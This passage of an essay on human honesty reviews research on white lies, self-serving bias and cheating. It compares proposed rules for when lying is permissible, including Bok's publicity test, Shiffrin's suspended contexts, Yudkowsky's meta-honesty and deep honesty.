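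People can also stay silent for selfish reasons. In the four experiments of *Legitimate lies* (2016), people who could profit from hiding the truth were more willing to withhold it than to state a falsehood. Both results make sense if people choose the kind of deception that bothers them least, as the guest did by saying nothing about the car. Their own comfort is a poor guide to what the hearer would want.

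The opposite mistake is to lie when the hearer would rather know. Researchers call a lie paternalistic if the liar has to assume that it is in the hearer's interest. Chicago Booth's *When lying helps, and when it hurts* contrasts telling a bride on her wedding day that she looks beautiful, which most people agree is kind, with telling a friend the same when they are trying on unflattering clothes and could still choose something else. People told paternalistic lies tended to doubt the liar's good intentions, feel that the liar had violated their autonomy, or think the liar had misjudged what they wanted.

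Liars often seem to misjudge when a lie is justified. Jensen and colleagues cite several studies in which people underestimated the benefits of telling the truth and overestimated the harm, especially when giving feedback. In one, by Levine and Taya Cohen, people who tried to be completely honest in every conversation for three days found it more pleasant than others had predicted. In research described in Nautilus' *When Liars Are Perceived as More Moral*, 70% of participants chose an honest evaluator for themselves over one who would lie to spare their feelings.

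This is consistent with the finding about silence. Those hearers were comparing a kind lie with an omission, often when the truth was of little use to them, whereas someone choosing an evaluator presumably wants to improve. If the guest gave an honest opinion of the sauce instead of a compliment, it might help a host who cooks for friends every week, but it probably wouldn't help one who is moving abroad tomorrow.

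### Cheating a little and still feeling honest

Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely (2008) proposed that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. In their experiments, participants solved number puzzles, and some could exaggerate their scores for money without being caught. Those participants did exaggerate, but by far less than they could have. The finding that people limit their cheating has held up well. Johannes Abeler and his colleagues (2019) combined 90 experiments and found that participants gave up about three quarters of the money they could have gained by lying.

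Self-image is only one possible reason for this restraint. People may also simply dislike lying or worry about what the researchers will think. Mazar and her colleagues found better evidence for their explanation in an experiment where people who first tried to recall the Ten Commandments didn't cheat, apparently because the exercise made them think about their own standards. But in 2018 Bruno Verschuere and his colleagues published a replication with more than 4,600 people in 19 laboratories, which found no such benefit. Those who recalled the commandments reported solving slightly more puzzles than those who didn't. This kind of moral reminder therefore looks like a weak safeguard.

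People who cheat may also credit their own ability for the result. Zoë Chance and three colleagues (2011) gave some participants a test with the answers printed at the bottom of the page. These participants scored higher than others, presumably by looking at the answers, and then expected to do just as well on a second test that had no answers. They kept expecting this even when the mistake cost them money. If that is right, people who have benefited from a lie may misremember how much it helped them, and so learn little from the experience. Two of the colleagues, Gino and Ariely, have had papers retracted, so the finding needs support from researchers with no connection to either of them.

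### How many bad lies would people approve?

None of these experiments gives a value for *f*, the share of harmful lies that a person wrongly approves, but they suggest that *f* varies a great deal with the situation. It was only about 1% in the coin-flip game, where players had nothing to gain by lying.

Having a side raises the figure. The auditors' approval of doubtful accounts rose by 8 percentage points. The law students' predictions differed by more than 30 points between the two sides, but the judges were in the middle, so the shift from a neutral position was perhaps 15. Suppose someone would approve 10% of harmful lies if they had no stake in them, and that a personal stake adds as much as it did in one of these experiments:

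| | *f* | Net points | Spillover cost per lie that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 10% | 63.0 | 3.50 |
| Stake adds 8 points | 18% | 41.4 | 1.64 |
| Stake adds 15 points | 25% | 22.5 | 0.71 |

These are rough guesses, because judging accounts and predicting verdicts are different from deciding whether to lie. If they are about right, bias alone doesn't make the strict rule better, though it would then take much less additional harm to do so. But someone who started at 20% would reach 35% with the larger shift, and would then do better never to lie.

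The same person can also err in the other direction, staying silent because lying is unpleasant even when a kind lie would have done more good. This reduces helpful lies without reducing harmful ones. The most dangerous cases are probably those where the liar gains, the harm is uncertain and the rule is vague enough to provide an excuse. The dented car meets all three conditions, while hiding a family from the Gestapo meets none.

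### Which checks help?

Telling people about the bias does little to reduce it. A reminder to be neutral didn't help the law students, and learning about the bias did little for participants in Babcock and colleagues' earlier motorcycle case. Those participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they were immune themselves.

Asking people to write down the weaknesses of their own side worked much better. Babcock and colleagues gave the case to 98 business students in pairs and had half of the pairs do this before negotiating.

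| | No list (26 pairs) | Listed weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Gap between the two sides' predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

With so few pairs, the true reduction in the gap could be anywhere from about $3,000 to $31,000. Participants could also have guessed from the instructions what the researchers hoped to see. But other researchers have also reduced overconfidence and several other biases by asking people to consider the opposite. Before deciding to say nothing, the guest could write down every reason the friend might want to know about the dent, including that water may get in and rust the door.

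Deciding in advance should help for the same reason that learning one's role late did. Before borrowing the car, the guest doesn't know whether silence will be convenient, and could decide then what to do about any damage. The replication suggests that the benefit may be small. Those participants were also valuing a lawsuit, so nobody knows how well people would keep to such a decision once they had a dent to hide.

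Kunda describes experiments by Philip Tetlock, one involving a murder trial, in which people weighed the evidence more carefully if they knew before seeing it that they would have to justify their judgements to others. Finding out afterwards, when they had already formed an impression, made no difference. So a person who plans to discuss their exceptions with someone every week may judge them better than one who looks for approval after telling a lie.

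Whom they ask also matters. Moore and colleagues note that people who are accountable to someone with known preferences tend to drift towards those preferences. The guest will learn more from someone whose answer is hard to predict than from a friend who always says "don't worry about it". The guest also needs to tell that person who gains from the silence.

The hearer is often the best person to ask. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, found that negotiators' self-serving views of what was fair weakened after they had bargained with the other side. Extra background information had strengthened those views, perhaps because it gave each side more to choose from. But Konow (2004), in *Blind Spots*, found that information made people more impartial, so learning more may help only in some cases. A borrower could ask the car's owner "Would you want to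 know about a small dent?" when collecting the keys, because asking when returning them would give the dent away.

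## Which rules with stated exceptions have been proposed, and how have they worked?

Two philosophers and Yudkowsky have proposed general rules about lying that try to settle the exceptions before they become tempting. Someone borrowing a car does this for a single exception by asking, when collecting the keys, whether small dents need to be reported.

One reason to state exceptions is that people seem to make them anyway. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* (2021) describes an experiment in which players reported a die roll to another player, some after taking an oath to tell the truth, with no exception for helpful lies. The oath sharply reduced lies that hurt the other player but had little or no effect on lies that helped both players.

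### Bok's test of publicity

The philosopher Sissela Bok proposed a rule with exceptions in *Lying* (1978). Fullinwider explains in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* that Bok begins by imagining a world where people don't usually tell the truth. You would have to check everything yourself, and you couldn't learn how, because you couldn't trust your textbooks. Everyone therefore gains a great deal from general truthfulness. Someone who lies for their own benefit relies on others to maintain that truthfulness without doing their own share, and can justify this only if they think they are special. Bok concludes that there is a strong presumption against lying, even when the liar would get away with it.

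Good enough reasons can overcome the presumption. Bok's procedure for finding out whether they do has roughly four steps:

1. Look for a truthful alternative.
2. Weigh the arguments for and against the lie, including its effect on truthfulness in general.
3. Ask how other reasonable people would respond to your reasons.
4. If possible, ask some of them. Start with friends and colleagues, then go to people whose outlook and commitments differ from yours.

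Bok proposes that a lie is justified only if a reasonable public would accept the defence of it. She wants outside opinions because people planning a lie easily convince themselves that it serves a good cause, and people who discover they have been lied to seldom agree. That last claim may be too strong, since listeners in Levine's research often preferred a kind lie to silence.

Bok describes a recruiter who invents rumours about job candidates, for example that one doesn't get along with her colleagues, to see how their referees react. The recruiter is proud of this method, but she hasn't imagined her own boss hearing a rumour about her just before deciding whom to promote. The boss might deny the rumour and still be left with a doubt, as one would expect from the experiments on retractions.

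In the numerical model, the person who recognises 90% of good lies but wrongly approves 20% of harmful ones has a net gain of 36 points. If they consult two people with equally good judgement, lie only when all three agree, and the three make mistakes independently, they approve 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the good lies and 0.2³ = 0.8% of the harmful ones. The gain rises to about 71 points. If all three make the same mistakes, consulting the others changes nothing. Bok's advice to ask people unlike yourself is therefore important, because they are less likely to share your mistakes.

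The main weakness of the test is that people seldom have time to use it. The guest has a second or two to say something about the dinner. Fullinwider accepts that people must often imagine what others would say, but then the liar's own judgement decides the case again. According to The New York Review of Books, Bok noted that people often group more serious lies with white lies, including ones told "on the spur of the moment", which leave no time for discussion.

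The test works better for situations that people can foresee. *Test to Determine Whether One Should Lie* adapts it for counsellors, allowing them to lie only as a last resort and only if the public would accept the choice. A group of counsellors could discuss typical cases long before facing one.

### Shiffrin's suspended contexts

Shiffrin's *Speech Matters* (2014) bases its exceptions on the kind of situation a speaker is in. She argues that people need sincere speech to understand one another and to settle conflicts without force. If everyone openly accepted the reason a liar acts on, it would be irrational to trust speakers. Her reply to critics, *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech* (2019), adds that this is true whether or not anyone discovers the lie, so her objection applies even to a perfectly contained lie.

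In some situations there is good reason to suspend the usual presumption that people mean what they say. Shiffrin calls these "justified suspended contexts", and polite hospitality is one of them. A host who has just served dinner may feel vulnerable, and the guests' remarks are meant first to put people at ease. A compliment the guest doesn't mean would probably be acceptable on this view. But if the host then asks whether to serve the same dish at a wedding, the purpose has changed and the guest should be frank. A guest who isn't sure what the host wants can ask.

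Critics have questioned how clear the boundaries of these contexts are. Shiffrin replies that a boundary can be real even if nobody knows exactly where it lies, and she doesn't think politeness leads down a slippery slope. She may be right about people who want to find the boundary, but a guest who dreads an awkward conversation could keep deciding that the host still needs reassurance.

Shiffrin also lets the householder answer falsely when the murderer asks where the friend is. Her reason is that telling the murderer would make the householder an accomplice, so the presumption of truthfulness can't apply to the answer. Constant would have said instead that the murderer has no right to the truth. In Shiffrin's terms the false answer isn't a lie, though it is one on the usual definition if the householder wants the murderer to take it as sincere.

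The permission is narrow. Simpson's review, also titled *Speech Matters*, explains that the householder may not volunteer an elaborate false story, or pretend to help the murderer while secretly working against him. The householder also may not lie about the penalty for murder, even if that lie would stop the killing. Shiffrin thinks a wrongdoer must still be able to believe what people tell him about how he could change course and make amends.

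This stops the householder from extending the exception by arguing that bad people don't deserve honesty. But it is hard to accept that someone should let a friend die rather than exaggerate a prison sentence. Simpson points out that Shiffrin expects communities to rebuild relations with people who have committed violence, so they can surely do the same with someone who tricked a murderer. Simpson suggests that an emergency can outweigh our strong reasons not to deceive even murderers. That is more plausible, though it means the householder has to weigh the reasons again.

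### Meta-honesty and the fugitive

Yudkowsky's *Meta-Honesty* (2018) starts from a rule he takes from the wizards in Ursula K. Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*, which is never to say anything literally false. The rule allows jokes and silence, and even true statements that mislead. He claims three advantages for it:

- People who see you keep the rule can believe you more easily, because lying would mean breaking a serious commitment.
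- Checking whether each sentence is true helps you notice your own distortions.
- It is "good for your soul". He admits that he is generalising from his own experience.

Yudkowsky had never urged other people to adopt this rule, because following it takes quick wits. For example, someone having a terrible day has to answer "How are you?" with something like "Getting along", since "Fine" would be false. He also couldn't promise to keep the rule himself, because he would lie to the Gestapo about Jews in his attic.

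You can sometimes keep a secret without lying by refusing to answer. A navy can have a policy of never saying which of its submarines carry nuclear weapons, so a refusal reveals nothing about any particular submarine. But suppose you spent last night hiding a fugitive marijuana seller from federal agents, and a friend casually asks what you did. If you refuse to answer only when you have something to hide, your refusal will give you away, so you would also have to refuse on some ordinary days.

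Invented numbers show how often. Say you hide a fugitive on one night in 1,000, and refuse to answer after a random share *r* of the other nights. The chance that a refusal means you hid a fugitive is then

1 / (1 + 999*r*).

To bring this below 1%, you would have to refuse to answer one in ten ordinary questions about your evening, and that would protect only one kind of secret. Agents who had never heard of your policy would still be suspicious.

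Yudkowsky therefore proposes a rule with two parts. First, be at least as honest as an unusually honest person. Second, if someone asks when you would lie, give them an accurate picture, and never lie about that. Under this rule, 1,000 evenings might look like this:

| What you did | Evenings | What you tell your friend |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed at home | 700 | "I stayed at home" |
| Went to the cinema | 250 | "I went to the cinema" |
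| Went on a secret date | 49 | "Sorry, I can't tell you" |
| Hid a fugitive | 1 | "I stayed at home" |

When you say "I stayed at home", it is true 700 times out of 701, and the exception is when you were helping a fugitive. A friend who knows your policy can conclude that you didn't go to the cinema or on a date, because you wouldn't lie about either, but you might still have been helping a fugitive. They can learn that you would lie about that by asking what you would do in such a case. Yudkowsky accepts that the lie still deceives the friend, who won't think of this possibility every time they ask about your evening.

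He tries to keep people from stretching the exceptions by requiring them to defend each one in public, even to someone who has never heard of the rule. This is close to Bok's test. He insists that the second part is "not an escape hatch" for people who want to lie more.

The second part, the rule against lying about when you would lie, needs a safeguard, because otherwise the Gestapo could ask whether you would lie about hiding Jews. Yudkowsky says nobody should use such questions to extract facts, and if someone does, everyone should decline to answer, whether or not they have anything to hide. Refusing works here because it covers only one narrow and unusual kind of question. He therefore thinks people can keep this rule without exceptions.

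Difficult cases still require judgement. Yudkowsky considers whether he would lie to hide a bank robbery he had committed during a temporary mental breakdown. He says he would first try to avoid outright lies but might conceal the robbery in the end. He would tell people whose dealings with him depended on his stability, and wouldn't try to keep up a lie if people began asking openly. A listener learns much more from an answer like this than from "I never lie".

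Yudkowsky also says his rule might do harm, because he suspects that people ignore any rule not labelled absolute. They call "don't kill" absolute, even though they exempt soldiers, because the label makes them hesitate. "Don't lie" already has less force, so openly discussing exceptions might weaken it further. People could reduce his proposal to the idea that a lie is fine as long as they would admit to it if asked exactly the right question.

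He offers this as speculation, and Sharif and Shu's study is some evidence against it, since workers kept to a target better when they had two emergency days. But Ainslie's case for bright lines supports the worry, because "Be as honest as an unusually honest person" is not a bright line. Yudkowsky himself cites the economist Robin Hanson's point that people often disagree about what ordinary norms require without realising it.

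### Misleading people with true statements

Zack M. Davis, in *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* (2019), replied that rules about outright lies don't cover most deception. Davis couldn't remember the last time he had told an unambiguous lie, because he seldom needed to. People who want to mislead can usually do so by choosing among true statements. Asking whether a statement is literally true doesn't stop them, because "literally true" can mean true as the listener will understand it or only true on some reading.

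Davis thinks that people who want to deceive but forbid themselves to lie will turn to the nearest method the rule allows. They will get good at it with practice and still think of themselves as honest.

Davis's example comes from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, in which a government institute wants to discredit a new alloy. Davis imagines a young scientist writing the institute's report. Every test shows that the alloy is better than steel, but the scientist's boss expects the report to criticize it. The scientist writes that a crack "may appear" after heavy use and that nobody can completely rule out an unknown molecular reaction, checking that each sentence is literally true. The public concludes that the alloy is dangerous, although the report contains no lies.

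The employee who tells the manager "I'm just checking the figures" does the same on a smaller scale. The preference in *Legitimate lies* for withholding the truth over lying fits Davis's argument, but it doesn't show that a rule against lying makes people mislead others more often. Without the rule, they might have misled others just as much and lied as well. Davis offers no better rule and accepts that this one has some value, since an enemy who can only select damaging truths can do less harm than one who can make up damaging claims.

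Some definitions of honesty are broad enough to cover such cases. Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, include avoiding deception and omissions, as well as lies, in their definition. A proposal called deep honesty turns a similar idea into practical advice. Shallow honesty means avoiding known falsehoods but still choosing which true things to say for their effect. Deep honesty means explaining what you really think and letting others decide how to respond. A grant applicant would mention their doubts about the project. The employee would tell the manager what was holding up the report, and the manager might know a way around it.

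People who favour deep honesty don't recommend it everywhere. Someone practising it can still keep some things private, speak gently, and withhold information from anyone who would use it to cause harm. Critics point out that frankness can be cruel, for instance if someone who turns down a date explains that the other person's facial scar is the reason.

Deep honesty would stop the scientist's report, because the report is meant to steer readers away from what the scientist believes. It is less clear that deep honesty would lead the guest to mention the dent. Its supporters suggest asking yourself whether what you said felt honest, but if Kunda is right about motivated reasoning, staying silent could feel honest to the guest.

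### Four years of meta-honesty

The LessWrong writer GradientDissenter tried to follow Yudkowsky's rule strictly for a little over four years. GradientDissenter writes in *Reflections on 4 years of meta-honesty* (2025) that the biggest benefit was probably becoming more honest. GradientDissenter used to invent excuses for being late, pretend to have heard of things, and give people insincere compliments. Paying attention to these lies mostly broke the habit, though some still slipped out.

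The rule also made GradientDissenter's motives clearer. GradientDissenter lied to a partner about having seen a television programme, traced the lie to childhood embarrassment about liking the wrong things, and eventually confessed.

The benefits for trust were smaller. On about four occasions, someone clearly took GradientDissenter's word more seriously because of the policy. GradientDissenter valued all the known benefits at less than $1,000 and thought a little extra effort could have achieved the same results by other means. People who hesitated to rely on GradientDissenter were usually worried about competence or knowledge, which a promise not to lie doesn't prove. The policy was also of little use with people outside GradientDissenter's social circle in the San Francisco Bay Area.

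Almost everyone who asked when GradientDissenter would lie was just curious after hearing about the policy. They tended to ask about things like murder, and lost interest when GradientDissenter wanted more details. One person seriously asked whether GradientDissenter would lie about some acquaintances knowing nothing of other people's bad behaviour, which GradientDissenter had just said was the case.

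The rule was harder to keep than it sounds because people have to predict what they would do in situations they have never faced, and it is easy to say "I'd never lie about that" before having anything to hide. They also have to remember what they said years earlier. GradientDissenter believed they had never broken the rule but wasn't certain, and sometimes anxiously asked friends to recall old conversations. Going over the memories seemed to make them less clear.

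GradientDissenter recommends being very honest, but wouldn't recommend meta-honesty to most people. Writing down each day's lies might work better. This is one person's account, with no count of lies before or after adopting the rule. Someone who volunteers for such a rule probably cares about honesty already. The fall in habitual lies could also have come from paying attention to them, which a strict rule or a diary might have encouraged too.

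A commenter on the account thought the main benefit was in not lying to oneself. If you tell a lie you hadn't planned for, admitting it means adding to the list of situations in which you lie. That is unpleasant, so you feel some pressure to decide that what you said was true. If you had already accepted lying in that situation, you can just admit that you lied. This reasoning resembles Festinger and Carlsmith's explanation of why the better-paid liars changed their minds less. The commenter found that deciding in advance made a real difference, but was describing only personal experience.

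Another commenter had made "never lie" a strong default, but still sometimes lied to bureaucracies, and to relatives and old friends who didn't seem to want so much honesty. The commenter was unsure whether lying to bureaucracies was right. The rule of acting as an unusually honest person would can't settle this, because people have to work out for themselves what such a person would do.

### Three days of complete honesty

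Levine and Cohen tested what happens when people try to be honest without exceptions. In the first experiments in *You can handle the truth* (2018), they randomly assigned people to be honest, to be kind, or to be conscious of how they communicated. Some participants did this in every conversation for three days, and others only imagined doing it.

Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie* reports that participants expected honesty to make them less happy than kindness would, and to strain their relationships. Instead, they found honesty more pleasant and less damaging than expected, and they felt closer to others. It didn't ruin their friendships, families or jobs. They did not misjudge kindness in the same way.

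Levine and Cohen also ran two laboratory experiments on difficult conversations, described in Chicago Booth's *People can handle the truth (more than you think)*. Participants answered personal questions honestly in front of someone close to them, or gave that person negative feedback. Again, the conversations went better than participants had predicted, because they had overestimated how badly the other person would react. Le (2025), in *Expressed and perceived honesty benefits relationships even when couples are not accurate*, found that honesty benefited romantic partners too.

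A guest deciding which compliments to permit should allow for these mistaken predictions. But the experiments compared complete honesty with what people expected of it, not with a rule that allows a few exceptions. Someone who allowed themselves one kind lie in an emergency might have had just as good a three days. Three days is also too short to show how a year of frank remarks would affect a friendship. And the participants probably didn't face situations where the truth would put someone in danger, such as hiding a fugitive.

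### Which spillovers do the rules prevent?

Meta-honesty gives the most direct protection against spillovers of content, because it requires people to notice every false thing they say. Bok's test does something similar when people use it, because they have to admit that a statement is a lie before they can defend the lie to others. Shiffrin's account may weaken this protection, because someone who has learned not to call a polite falsehood a lie has less reason to keep track of it.

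The literal-truth rule offers little protection here. Debaters and lawyers came to favour the side they were assigned, and Davis's scientist could likewise spend a week collecting true statements against the alloy and come to believe it is dangerous. None of these rules forbids the student to rehearse a falsehood in private. But the student could borrow the idea behind meta-honesty by telling a friend exactly when they use the sentence about willpower and which decisions it must not affect.

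The only direct evidence on whether exceptions make lying a habit is GradientDissenter's experience, in which stating exceptions was accompanied by fewer lies. Bok's presumption against lying should also keep lies rare if people take it seriously. Shiffrin's exception for hospitality permits untruths that come up every week, so a habit has more chance to form. The diary studies are reassuring about occasional small lies, but they didn't test whether polite compliments lead to lies about other things.

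The rules differ most in how much judgement they require. At the murderer's door, Shiffrin's exception is hard to stretch because it covers only certain information, but it is much easier to stretch at the dinner table. Bok's test offers the strongest protection when people actually consult others who have nothing to gain, and much less when they only imagine the conversation. Meta-honesty relies on other people asking questions, and GradientDissenter was hardly ever asked any. Expecting to answer them may still have helped, as it did in Tetlock's experiments. A weekly conversation about exceptions would ensure that somebody asks.

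Researchers could compare the rules by randomly assigning participants to promise never to lie, to follow meta-honesty and have that weekly conversation, or to follow no rule. The people participants talk to would need to record whether they had been misled, because a participant who had learned to deceive with true statements could honestly report telling no lies.
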